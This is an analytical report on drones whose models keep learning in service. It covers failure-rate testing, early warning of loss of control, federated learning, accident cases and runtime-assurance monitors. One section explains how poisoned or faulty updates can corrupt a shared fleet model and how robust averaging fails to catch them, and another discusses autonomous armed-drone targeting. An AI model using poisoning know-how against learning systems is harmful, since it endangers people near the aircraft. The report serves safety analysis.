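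Detecting a doubling of the failure rate, from 1 in 1,000 flights to 2 in 1,000, takes about 8,000 flights with the same formula and error limits as before. Over those flights, the operator would expect 8 failures at the old rate and 16 at the new one. A single drone that flies ten times a day would need more than two years. If the model changed every week, the operator would need over 1,100 flights a day to judge one version before the next replaced it.

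As drones become more reliable, operators need more flights to detect a decline. At Skydio's stated goal of 1 failed landing in 10,000 flights, detecting a doubling of the failure rate would take about 80,000 flights.

### Warning signs before loss of control

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Wageningen University looked for a sign that appears before a failure. van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, used critical slowing down, a pattern known from ecology and climate research. As a system approaches instability, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A simple version is

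next deviation = r · present deviation + noise

After five steps, about 3% of a disturbance remains if r is 0.5, and 59% remains if r is 0.9. In this model, r is also the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the one before it, so software can estimate r without a model of the aircraft.

The researchers measured each rotor's speed and processed the readings at 500 a second. They subtracted a short moving average to remove slow trends, then calculated the autocorrelation over a sliding 0.6-second window. They chose the window so that an undamaged drone had autocorrelation values around 0.5. A shift towards 1 indicates approaching instability.

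To develop that approach, they cut pieces off the propellers of an autonomous quadrotor, one propeller at a time. With 30% damage, the quadrotor consistently lost control and shot upwards. With 15%, it did so only occasionally, in demanding flight. They completed 247 flights of about a minute each with 0%, 10% or 15% damage. The flights included hovering, circles and sharper manoeuvres, some in the wind from a large fan.

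In the illustrated flights, the drone with 10% damage followed its path almost as closely as the undamaged one, so an operator watching the path would have had little warning. The autocorrelation rose only slightly. The researchers took the median value for each rotor in each flight and compared damaged with undamaged flights. A randomly chosen median from a flight with 10% damage was higher than one from an undamaged flight 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At 15% damage, the figure was 76%. These comparisons included the three intact rotors, which made the difference smaller.

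A single flight with mild damage would therefore be hard to distinguish from a normal one. Wind also raised the autocorrelation, which made the distinction harder, although the effect of 15% damage remained visible. In 120 flights with a human pilot and different control software, a similar quadrotor could still hover at 55% damage. Its autocorrelation also rose with damage, but at higher damage levels.

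In a follow-up, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) used the indicator to forecast loss of control. Several detectors, each with a different window length, compare the indicator's recent values with those of normal flight and those expected near loss of control. The detector with the shortest window normally responds first. If the trend continues, those with longer windows should follow in order, and the differences in window length give an estimate of the time left before control is lost.

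The researchers tested this on recordings from four quadrotors with 91 losses of control. In 83 of these, they had deliberately spun the drone at up to 2,000 degrees a second until it became unstable. The method gave up to 0.9 seconds of warning, and about 0.44 seconds on average for one of the drones. At 15 m/s, a drone covers almost seven metres in 0.44 seconds. A person can't react in that time, but an automatic system might.

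The other eight losses of control were sudden, uncontrolled climbs on two quadrotors that the researchers had not used to set up the detectors. The method detected all eight, four of which happened outdoors, but its outdoor estimates of the time left before loss of control were off by about three seconds on average. It also raised false alarms on one of 13 normal indoor flights and on the only outdoor flight without a loss of control, during a period of worrying rotor oscillations. The researchers used normal flight data from each drone and changed two window lengths for one of them, so the transfer was not fully automatic.

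The indicator detects approaching instability, whatever the cause. A chipped propeller, a delayed sensor reading or a learned model that makes the controller overcorrect could all produce the same warning, though neither study tested a controller that was learning. The indicator does not directly measure how close the limit is, and it needs a reference from normal flight. If the drone was already close to instability when engineers recorded that reference, there may be little change left to detect. Rotor speeds also do not reveal a vision error while the aircraft is stable. If the camera model misses a wire, a drone flying smoothly towards it will have normal readings until it hits the wire.

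## What happens when a fleet shares what its drones learn?

One drone's camera model may miss a kind of wire that already appears in another drone's labelled images. If the drones share what they learn, the first can learn to detect such wires without flying near one. The simplest way to share is to collect the images in one place and train a single model on them. Federated learning leaves the images where they are and combines models trained on them separately. This avoids sending large numbers of sensitive pictures by radio, but a model update can still leak information about the images used to produce it, as Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026) warn in *Federated Learning for Object Detection*.

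### Federated averaging, step by step

The standard method, federated averaging, repeats four steps.

1. A server sends every drone the same model.
2. Each drone trains its copy on its own labelled images.
3. Each drone sends its new parameters to the server and keeps the images.
4. The server averages the parameters, and the result becomes the model for the next round.

The average gives each drone a weight in proportion to its number of training images:

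θ_shared = Σ (n_k / N) · θ_k

Here θ_k stands for the parameters from drone k, n_k for its number of images and N for the total. The fleet can receive the average as a gated update or load it automatically in flight.

Suppose three drones have 8,000 frames of desert, 1,500 of farmland and 500 of forest. Their weights are 80%, 15% and 5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the model have a single parameter, whose best value is 10 over desert, 20 over farmland and 50 over forest. If each drone finds its own best value, the shared value is

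0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 50 = 13.5

This value is nearly right for the desert but far too low for the forest. Equal weights would give 26.7, which is better for the forest but almost five times as far from the best desert value as this one.

Near-identical frames also count in full toward the weights, so a drone that hovers over one dune for five minutes can outweigh one that has photographed 500 different places.

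### Why local models pull apart

If each drone took only one training step between averages, using all its images, federated averaging would match training on the pooled data. Each drone would subtract its own gradient g_k from the same starting point θ, and the average would be

θ − η · Σ (n_k / N) · g_k

which is exactly the step that pooled training would take. But sending the model after every step would use a lot of radio capacity, so drones usually take many steps first. After the first step, each drone calculates its gradient at a different point, and its parameters move further towards the best values for its own terrain.

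The average of the finished models can then differ from the best shared model. Suppose a desert drone and a forest drone have the same number of frames, with losses of (θ − 10)² and 4(θ − 50)². The forest loss rises more steeply, so pooled training settles at 42, where the average loss is 640. If each drone trains until it reaches its own optimum, the average of the two models is 30, where the average loss is 1,000. With neural networks, two drones may also store the same ability in different parameters, and averaging can damage both versions.

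More frequent averaging reduces this divergence. Engineers can also penalise each drone's model for moving far from the shared one, as FedProx does, or correct each training step by the estimated difference between the drone's update direction and the fleet's, as SCAFFOLD does. These methods don't always help. *FedRS-Bench* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on aerial and satellite images. With a small network, the mean score over four tests was 56.4% for plain averaging, 56.1% for FedProx and 51.2% for SCAFFOLD.

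### When a drone does better with its own model

A local model fits its own terrain but learns from fewer images. For the one-parameter example, suppose each frame gives an independent estimate of the best value with a standard deviation of σ = 300. The typical errors are

own model: σ / √n_k

shared model: √(σ²/N + (13.5 − best value)²)

| Terrain | Frames | Best value | Typical error of own model | Typical error of shared model |
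|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 8,000 | 10 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Farmland | 1,500 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Forest | 500 | 50 | 13.4 | 36.6 |

The shared model works best in the desert, but the desert drone would do slightly better with its own model because it has plenty of data. The farmland drone gains from sharing because its best value is fairly close to the average. The forest drone should keep its own model unless it has very few images. With 50 images, its own model's error would be about 42, compared with about 38 for the shared model.

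This comparison assumes that each drone stays over its own terrain. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) reports tests of three methods for local models on collections of small photographs. As the mix of classes differed more between participants, the models improved on their own participant's data but got worse on a balanced test of all the classes. A forest drone with an excellent local model may therefore be a poor replacement when the farmland drone breaks down.

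A compromise is to share most of the network but keep a separate final part, or head, for each kind of terrain. *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Federated Learning for UAV Swarms Across Heterogeneous Environments* (Mahmood, Shakeel and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 40 drones over city, village, forest and lake. The software picks a head by comparing a statistical signature of the incoming data with those of the four environments, and mixes the two most likely heads when the choice is unclear.

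After a simulated move from forest to city, plain federated averaging ended at 82% accuracy and the full system at nearly 97%. Keeping drones grouped by their starting environment gave 90%, which shows how much accuracy they lose by using a forest model after leaving the forest. The separate heads explain little of the gap between plain averaging and the full system. A version that first averaged within groups of drones, but had no separate heads, reached 93%. When the researchers added the system's parts one by one, the heads raised overall accuracy only from 94.8% to 95.6%. The simulation used invented sets of 24 numbers instead of images, and it assumed that the operator knew all four environments and their boundaries in advance.

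### Experiments with unequal images

Real images give a better idea of what sharing can add. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues at Sherpa.ai, which sells a federated learning platform, divided military drone photographs among four cloud servers standing in for drones, giving each server a different mix of targets. They scored detectors by mean average precision, from 0 to 1. The smallest of their best-performing models averaged 0.467 when each server trained alone, 0.714 with federated averaging and 0.732 with pooled images.

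Some of that gain comes from having more pictures, since each isolated model trained on only part of the collection. Federated averaging did not match pooled training for every target, scoring 0.768 for rocket launchers compared with 0.840. The communication load was manageable. Each server sent and received about 16 MB per round, and limiting the links to 600 kilobits a second lengthened the ten-round training of a similar model from 2 hours to 3 hours 20 minutes.

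Zhao and colleagues divided aerial and satellite images more unequally, among 135 participants that each had between 114 and 1,559 images from a single source. A forest looks very different at 10 metres per pixel and at 0.3 metres, and many participants had images of only seven or eight of the 15 classes. On one common test, isolated models scored 14% on average, compared with 55% for plain averaging and 62% for pooled training. The isolated models were bound to do badly, because a model cannot recognise a class it has never seen. The result shows how much sharing helps a drone that may have to work anywhere, but it is little evidence of how much sharing helps one that always works in the same area.

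When drones collect different kinds of data, sharing can help them more but fall further short of training on all the data together. *Tiny-DroNeRF* (2026) divided 100 benchmark pictures of a Lego model equally among four simulated nano-drones, which learned to reconstruct the scene in 3D. When all four had similar views, the shared model's squared error was about 15% lower than the best single drone's and 15% higher than with pooled training. When each drone had different views, the shared model's error was about a third lower than the best single drone's, but roughly twice that of pooled training. Each drone had 25 pictures and therefore equal weight in the shared model, so the difference came entirely from what the pictures showed.

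Unequal data does not harm training on every task. *On Privacy-Preserving Image Transmission in Low-Altitude Networks* (2026) describes a simulated model that compresses drone images for radio transmission, and its training loss hardly changed even when the participants' data differed severely. According to the study, the type of network explains this result. The task may also matter, because a model can reconstruct a picture without identifying what it shows.

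None of these experiments trained a shared model on drones in flight. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite earlier work by Lu and Sun, who used federated training to produce a detector and then ran it on a real drone, but that only tests whether the finished model runs on the aircraft. Most of the experiments also kept each participant's data fixed. *Spatiotemporal Continual Federated Learning for Agentic Multi-UAV Edge Networks* (2026) addresses forgetting and unequal data together, but for drones that serve as flying radio base stations.

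### AdaptFly's shared prompts

A fleet can also share small adjustments without changing the model. *AdaptFly* does this for segmentation, which assigns a class such as road or tree to every pixel. Its adjustments are prompts, which are extra numbers that the software adds to the model's input.

The drone first has to detect that it has entered a new domain, such as rain. For each new image, the software calculates the mean μ and spread σ of the signals from an early layer of the network and compares them with a running average from recent images. For one signal, the difference is

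D = ½ · (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / σ₂² + ½ · (σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / σ₁²

where 1 marks the running average and 2 the new image. If nothing has changed, D is 1. If the spread stays at 0.1 and the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.3, D rises to 5. The software averages D over all the signals and starts adapting when the result passes a threshold. As with any reference that moves with the data, a slow change such as dusk may never trigger adaptation.

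A drone with a powerful computer searches for a prompt, which is a set of small colour changes to the 0.1% of pixels where the model's predictions are least certain. It tries many changes and keeps those that lower the entropy of the predictions. A server on the ground converts the result into a compact form of about 24 to 32 kilobytes and stores it with a numerical description of the scene. Weaker drones look up the stored prompts whose descriptions best match their own view, so they only have to run the model, without any search or training of their own.

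The main tests used recorded drone images and a model trained on street scenes from Cityscapes. The score is the overlap between predicted and correct areas, averaged over the classes. On the drone collection UAVid, the results were:

| Method | Overlap |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.2% |
| Weaker drone with prompts prepared in advance | 70.2% |
| Prompt converted from a stronger drone's | 72.6% |
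| Stronger drone with its own prompt | 73.0% |

The converted prompt kept most of the stronger drone's gain, so sharing can work between drones with unequal computers. But the search is slow on small hardware, taking 1.1 and 1.8 seconds per image on two embedded computers. A drone flying at 15 m/s travels 17 to 27 metres in that time.

The researchers also flew one strong and two weak drones over a campus, in overcast weather and heavy rain, with the server in a ground vehicle. They published only example images from these flights, and the comparison shows the stronger drone's method. The outdoor test therefore does not measure how much the weaker drones gained from sharing.

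They also did not test what happens when a shared prompt is wrong. Like the entropy-based methods described earlier, the search can reinforce a mistake. A prompt that leads the model to confidently mistake wet road for water could enter the shared store and reach drones that lack the computing power to search for a better one.

### How sharing spreads both experience and faults

The main benefit of sharing is that every drone can learn from rare conditions that only a few have met. A drone that meets fog on 1% of its flights will need 100 flights on average to record any. A fleet of 50 such drones in different places, each flying once a day, will record fog about every second day. But the foggy frames may have very little weight in the averaging, so what was learned from them may be lost.

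A bad update spreads as widely as a good one. Suppose a fault in the model causes one failure per 1,000 flights. A single drone that flies five times a day would have a failure about every 200 days, while a fleet of 200 would have about one a day. The larger fleet reveals the fault much sooner, but every drone has it in the meantime.

Shared models also weaken backups. Suppose an operator sends a second drone to inspect a landing site, and each drone misses a hazard 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.01% of cases. If a tenth of each drone's misses come from a fault that both models share, the chance is

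0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)² ≈ 0.11%

The two drones are then about 11 times as likely to fail together as the calculation that assumes independence suggests. If both carry the same model file and see the hazard from the same angle, the second may add almost no protection. If every drone in the fleet has the same fault, there is also no spare to send instead.

### Poisoned updates and honest outliers

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting what a model learns from. An adversary could influence what the cameras see, as an enemy in wartime already does in part, or how people or software label the images. An adversary who takes control of a drone or its link could also influence the update itself.

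Plain averaging puts no limit on how far one corrupted update can move the shared value. If the forest drone in the earlier example reported 5,050 instead of 50, the shared value would rise from 13.5 to 263.5, even though that drone has only 5% of the weight. Faults matter as much as attacks here. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, lists faulty hardware, badly calibrated cameras and mixed-up labels among the possible causes of a corrupted update.

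Robust averaging limits the influence of extreme updates. One version takes the median of each parameter, which in the example is 20 whether the forest drone reports 50 or 5,050. But a correct forest value of 50 then has no more influence than a value of 21. Weighting the median by the number of frames makes this worse. The desert drone has more than half the total weight, so the result is always its value, here 10, and the method gives no protection if that drone is faulty.

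Malkani measured these effects with medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions, about the size of a small drone fleet. Several well-known rules don't work in groups this small. Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five members to withstand one bad member, and Bulyan, a stricter rule, needs seven.

Malkani trained models with each member in turn sending corrupted updates, then repeated the training with that member absent. This separated the damage done by the attack from the damage done by losing the member's honest data. In a collection of skin images, one centre held 53.4% of the training data. When that centre sent corrupted updates, accuracy under rules for combining updates that ignored each member's size fell by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points because the centre's honest data were missing, and by only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the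 attack. Under rules that relied on each member's share of the data, the attack reduced accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points. A fleet that depended on one drone for its desert images would probably face the same problem, since even a perfect defence can't replace the images it excludes.

The robust rules without size weighting also discounted whichever honest member sent the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease data this was the smallest hospital, but in the other two collections it tended to be a larger member. Such rules can therefore discount a drone with unusual data even when it has plenty of data. An honest drone over rare terrain is likely to send unusual updates, and the other drones may lack the experience it has gained there.

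The problem is hard to avoid because the server receives only parameters. According to the survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), defences that exclude distant updates basically assume that all participants have similar data. *ProDiGy* (2025) adds that differences between honest participants make an attack harder to detect, so a looser rule that keeps the forest drone may also let in a harmful update. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) proposes a rule with less bias, but its tests used small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects. *LEAN* (2026) does not address the problem because it assumes that every participant is honest.

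Comparing forest drones only with other forest drones would be fairer, but it requires several drones over each kind of terrain. If only one drone flies over forest, the operator needs another way to check its update, such as testing it on labelled forest images.

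## What can go wrong in flight, and what limits the harm?

If nobody tests the forest drone's update, the next sign of a fault may be a collision. There appears to be no public report of an accident attributed to a drone that kept learning in service. This is weak evidence of safety, because few drones learn in service and operators don't publish every crash. The closest precedent is the 1967 X-15 crash, in which the aircraft's controller adjusted its own gains. Any account of how learning could cause a crash therefore has to draw on known mechanisms and on accidents with other causes.

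### Accidents in unfamiliar surroundings

Ingenuity, NASA's Mars helicopter, crashed on its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024. Its navigation software estimated speed by tracking details on the ground with a downward-looking camera. Engineers had designed it for up to five flights over flat, pebbly terrain, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). By Flight 72, the helicopter was flying over steep sand ripples with few details to track.

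The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, its software could no longer find enough details. Investigators think it most likely landed with too much sideways speed, hit the slope of a ripple and tipped so abruptly that all four blades snapped, though other scenarios also fit the data. SpaceNews reported that Håvard Grip, the helicopter's former chief pilot, gave the root cause as "visually bland terrain", possibly combined with steep slopes.

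There had been a warning four weeks earlier, when Flight 70 over similar sand ended in a rough landing, according to NASA's *Ingenuity’s View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70*. On Flight 6, a simple safeguard had let the helicopter land safely after a serious fault, because its software stopped using visual navigation just before touchdown. JPL had added this rule in case the rotors raised dust, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mars helicopter lands safely after serious inflight anomaly*. Such a rule can't help much when tracking fails about 12 seconds before landing.

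The crash is evidence about unfamiliar surroundings, not about learning, because the software tracked the ground by a fixed method.

Surroundings can also change faster than a drone can be retrained. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Arizona, one after the other. Workers had put up the crane less than two and a half hours before the first impact, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon found no fault in the drones or their technology and planned to change its procedures. A pilots' association disagreed and saw signs of a systemic problem, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. None of these accounts mentions learning, but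 the collisions show that drones with the same equipment and procedures can fail at the same obstacle.

### A missed branch and a collision

Suppose a drone updates its obstacle detector with images from its own flights and with pseudo-labels. A collision could follow in five steps.

| Step | What could stop it | How that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The drone avoids dense trees, so few images show thin branches | Planned flights near branches, and reserved space for them in the replay memory | Nobody notices the gap, or the flights are too risky |
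| The model labels missed branches as sky and trains on those labels | People label a random sample of frames | A branch two pixels wide may be invisible to them too |
| The update raises the miss rate | A labelled test set with a separate score for branches | The set contains too few branches, or only branches in leaf |
| The drone flies towards a branch that the new model misses | A laser or radar triggers braking | The branch lies between the laser beams, or fog disturbs the sensor |
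| The drone hits the branch | Low speed and guards around the propellers | Twigs get through the guards, or the drone falls on someone |

People can spend days or weeks on labelling and testing, but once the drone is flying towards a branch, the remaining safeguards may have less than two seconds to work.

### Time to stop

A drone flying at speed v that brakes at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 15 m/s and 6 m/s², that is 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres. The drone also travels some distance before it starts to brake. The table assumes an obstacle first visible at 40 metres and a camera that takes 30 frames a second.

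| What triggers the braking | Distance before braking | Total distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five suspicious readings in a row, at 30 a second | 2.5 m | 21 m | Stops 19 m short |
| Test on a window of 16 frames | 8 m | 27 m | Stops 13 m short |
| Remote pilot who reacts in 1.5 seconds | 22.5 m | 41 m | Hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s |
| Test on a window of 64 frames | 32 m | 51 m | Hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s |

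An alarm that needs 64 frames therefore cannot prevent this collision. It can help if it sounds earlier, for example when the drone enters fog, and slows the drone before any obstacle appears. At 8 m/s, the drone needs only 5.3 metres to stop.

Swerving takes less room than stopping. With a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s², the drone moves two metres to the side in 0.8 seconds while travelling about 12 metres forward. However, swerving is safe only if the space beside the obstacle is free, and a detector that has just missed one branch is not a reliable way to check that.

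A thin branch may not be visible at 40 metres. If the camera can pick it up only within 12 metres, a drone with a 0.2-second reaction time must fly no faster than about 11 m/s to stop in time.

### A simpler controller in reserve

Runtime assurance limits what a learned controller may do rather than proving it correct, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. A trusted monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when a safety limit is near. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, pairs this monitor and safe controller with a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers and for updating control systems during operation, which is close to what a learning drone does.

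To prevent collisions, the monitor could let the learned controller fly only while

d > v · t + v²/(2a) + m

Here d is the measured distance to the nearest obstacle, t the reaction time and m a safety margin. With t = 0.2 seconds and m = 2 metres, the limit on d at 15 m/s is 23.75 metres.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to check such a limit. Engineers can calculate the safe states before the flight, as in this formula, or the software can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the drone's current state and check that it ends safely. Engineers can also choose how the software intervenes. A Simplex monitor would switch to full braking 23.75 metres from the obstacle. A filter would change the learned controller's commands gradually and only as much as necessary. At 15 metres, for example, it would still allow a speed of about 11 m/s.

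Neither method depends on how the learned controller works, so engineers don't have to redesign the monitor after every update. But the monitor needs a correct value of d. If that value comes from the same camera model that missed the branch, the monitor will not brake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicated components can share design faults, which is why designers combine different algorithms or sensors. The paper applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control.

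The formula also assumes a braking rate. If worn propellers reduce it from 6 to 4 m/s², the drone needs 28 metres to stop, and the monitor switches too late.

### A wrong thrust model and loss of control

In the throttle example, steady flight made the model underestimate *a*, the acceleration that full throttle adds. Deliberate excitation could prevent this, unless the operator has switched it off to protect picture quality. In that case, parameter limits could stop the drift if the true value of *a* lies within them.

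Common autopilots already learn one number of this kind, the throttle needed to hover. Mackay (2016), in *learned hover throttle in master*, told fellow developers of the open-source autopilot ArduPilot that the software would now learn this value during gentle hovers and save it for later flights. Hovering provides enough information to learn a single number. But a steady updraught could make the value too low, and the next flight would start with that error.

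PX4, another open-source autopilot, also estimates the hover throttle in flight, but by default keeps it within 0.2 of a user-set value. A user in the PX4 support forum thread *Helicopter flying_but_ground_detect detection false alarm* had set this value to 0.5 for a helicopter that needed about 0.25. The limit kept the estimate from going below 0.3 to the correct value, and the autopilot classified the helicopter as landed while it was still flying.

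*Fly away dangerous racer 250 1.9.1 px4*, another thread on the forum, describes a racing drone that hovered at about 31% throttle although its hover throttle was set to 50%. The software wrongly registered a landing and lowered the thrust, then detected movement and recovered the drone before it crashed. A wrongly learned value could have the same effect as this wrong setting.

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed at a test range in Oregon after a false landing signal. They cut power to their propellers four minutes apart, at heights of 66 and 56 metres. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report, says that faulty readings from the lidar, a laser distance sensor, made the software treat the drones as landed. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the finding of the National Transportation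 Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, that a recent software update had caused a wrong altitude indication. Bloomberg reported that rain had interfered with the sensors, but according to FLYING, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area. None of these accounts attributes the fault to learning.

A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that Amazon's previous drone also had two contact switches underneath, and that its software confirmed a landing only when two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon denies that the switches would have prevented the crashes and says it has found other ways to perform the same function. A learned thrust value needs a similar cross-check before the software uses it in deciding whether to stop the motors.

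If a wrong thrust model gets past the parameter limits, engineers can still find it before take-off by testing it on a recording of a hard climb. That test can't catch drift that develops during the flight, when the last defence is to switch to a backup controller with fixed parameters. The rotor-speed indicator of van Beers and colleagues could trigger the switch, though it may leave less than a second to act.

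Height determines whether the switch helps. Suppose the drone is falling at 3 m/s, the switch takes half a second and the backup can slow the fall at 4 m/s². The drone then falls another

3 × 0.5 + 3²/(2 × 4) ≈ 2.6 metres

A drone that would recover high above a field would hit a bridge deck from two metres up. The backup controller also fails if it uses the same learned hover throttle as the main controller.

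### A misidentified object and a wrong action

A drone that flies perfectly can still do harm if it misidentifies an object. A crop sprayer might treat seedlings as weeds, for example. The consequences are worst for armed drones, and a demonstration in Sweden in January 2026 showed that software can turn a classification directly into an attack. A low-cost armed drone from BAE Systems Bofors, with vision software from Scaleout, detected and ranked possible targets, then flew to an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. All the computing ran on board. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the pilot could intervene but didn't need to, and the mission took less than 320 seconds, including about 200 seconds of searching.

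No account of the demonstration describes a model that learned during the flight. But suppose a similar drone does keep learning, and its winter recordings contain many armoured vehicles and hardly any snow-covered tractors. Unless the operator thinks to add pictures of such tractors, the model may give one the pseudo-label "armoured vehicle" and train on it. A person could correct the label, but will probably never see it if the software sends people only the frames the model is uncertain about. A test set might not catch the resulting error unless it includes snow-covered tractors.

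Ordinary runtime assurance offers little protection here, since the drone is stable and far from any obstacle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work on runtime assurance deals with collisions and similar dangers to the vehicle. Its method for cars also checks whether a command would take the car into a restricted region or make the mission impossible to complete. A similar check on a drone could block an attack inside a protected area, but it would not protect a tractor outside that area.

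The remaining safeguard is a person who has to approve the action. This fails if the enemy jams the radio link and the drone is allowed to act without approval. It can also fail when the link works, because the operator may have only a few seconds to decide and only a blurred picture and a high-confidence label from the software to go on.

Misidentification can cause a distance error as well. Tom's Hardware notes that a drone can estimate distance without a depth sensor if the software knows the object's size:

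distance = f · true height / height in the image

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high that appears 30 pixels high in the image is 50 metres away. If the detector classifies it as a truck 3 metres high, the calculated distance is 100 metres. A civilian drone that relied on this calculation could brake far too late.

### Why confident errors do more harm

Suppose an unnecessary slowdown counts as 1 unit of harm and a crash as 1,000. To keep the expected harm low, the drone should slow down whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds 0.1%. If the detector gives a branch a probability of 40%, the drone slows down, which does at most 1 unit of harm. If the detector gives 0.05%, the drone flies on, and the expected harm is only 0.5 units if that probability is right. But if a branch is actually present in 5% of such cases, the expected harm is 50 units.

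Engineers can use a model's uncertainty to slow the drone, alert a pilot or select a frame for labelling. Confident errors trigger none of these responses, and they are a particular danger with entropy minimization and pseudo-labels. Uncertainty is useful only if the drone can respond to it safely, and a detector that is uncertain about every tree would keep the drone hovering outside the forest.

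### Testing each version before it flies

A test result applies only to the set of parameters that was tested. If a version completes n independent flights without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 such flights, the bound is about 1 failure in 1,000 flights. If the fleet makes 100 flights a day and loads a new version every day, each version makes only 100 flights, and even without a failure the bound is about 3 in 100.

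Test results from last month's parameters still apply if today's version behaves the same way, but someone has to check that it does. For example, a thrust model that passed every test with its parameter a at 20 can make the drone unstable once a drifts below 6.

Before approving a gated update, engineers test the frozen candidate on labelled examples from each condition. Many would also run it in shadow mode and load it onto a few drones first, so that a fault does not reach the whole fleet at once.

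Shadow mode is safe because the candidate model does not control the drone, but this also makes the test incomplete. The candidate receives only the views that result from the current model's steering. If the candidate would have turned slightly too late, the drone never reaches the awkward position that the late turn would have caused, so the candidate's errors cannot build up as they could if it were flying. Testing for this requires cautious flights under the candidate's control, with a backup ready.

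Rollback means restoring an earlier approved version after a problem. The operator needs the complete earlier version, including its normalization statistics and monitor settings, and needs to know which drones carry the faulty one. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026), a sales document, warns of fleets with no central record of which version ran where or what data shaped it.

Restoring the earlier parameters leaves any pseudo-labels from the faulty model in the training data, where they can spoil the next update unless someone removes them. The earlier version may also be out of date. For example, a detector from September might be a poor replacement in January. Swapping models in mid-flight carries the same risk as a reset, so it is usually safer to land first.

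### What Scaleout says it does

Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, described to TechRadar in September 2026 a procedure in which an operator must approve a retrained model before it is used. After a person labels the selected frames, engineers train the model further on site and test it against a benchmark. The retrained model can also run in shadow mode before approval. A unit that loses its link keeps using its last approved model. Hellander warned that uncontrolled retraining mid-mission "creates serious assurance problems".

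Some press reports suggest otherwise. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal, citing Ars Technica, writes that Scaleout's algorithms can continue training during a combat mission. Defence Blog's headline, *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, makes a similar claim. Scaleout's marketing may have encouraged this reading, since its *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises drones that "learn and operate" in the Arctic and models that train on the device.

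More detailed accounts place the retraining on the ground. According to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*, drones and other devices send selected updates to computers at platoon or company level for retraining, and receive new versions when a connection is available. In a June 2026 demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, a computer that had lost its link continued what Scaleout Systems calls active learning. РБК-Україна's *Дрони НАТО обійдуть РЕБ* describes this as continued training by field nodes, and Tom's Hardware says both computers in the test were ground nodes.

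The term "active learning" may explain part of the confusion. Hellander uses it to mean choosing frames for a person to label, which can continue without a link or any change to the model. His account is the most specific about approval and fits the ground nodes in the June test. But Scaleout is a vendor, so its description of a procedure is not independent evidence that every customer follows it. CSIS found that Ukrainian authorities let companies train models on selected military data in a protected environment, which provides some outside support for the general approach.

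### The cost of waiting

While engineers test an update, the drones keep flying with the outdated model. Suppose the current detector misses 10% of snow-covered branches and a good update would lower this to 5%. If approval takes 14 days and the fleet passes 200 such branches a day, waiting causes 140 extra misses.

A bad update that raised the miss rate to 31% for the same 14 days would cause 588 extra misses. So if the tests catch every bad update, gating prevents more misses than it causes when more than about 19% of updates are bad. If approval takes two days, that threshold falls to about 3%. Faster testing is especially valuable in war, where conditions can change within a day. Hellander told reporters that he wants to release several new versions in a single day or operation, because a model trained in a desert works badly in a city.

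Civil approval can take much longer. Claims Journal reports that the US aviation regulator approved Amazon's changes, including those to the altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025, 12 weeks after the crashes of December 2024. That time also included finding the cause, developing a fix and testing it. Amazon suspended its delivery flights in January, which it said was mainly because of dust near the sensors, and resumed them in April. An operator waiting for a better snow detector could also suspend flights on snowy days, or have its drones fly more slowly.

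## Do aviation and military rules allow a drone to keep learning?

Aviation authorities approve a particular version of an aircraft, so Amazon needed approval for its altitude changes. No general law forbids a drone from learning in service, and many small drones fly without anyone certifying their software. For certified aircraft, authorities are preparing to accept new versions of a learned model one at a time, but none appears to have published a way to approve a model that keeps changing in flight.

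### Why certification assumes a fixed configuration

A type certificate is an authority's approval of an aircraft design, including its software. The manufacturer shows that the design meets the safety requirements. Every aircraft it then builds has to match that design, so test results from one aircraft apply to the others. Any change to the design needs approval first.

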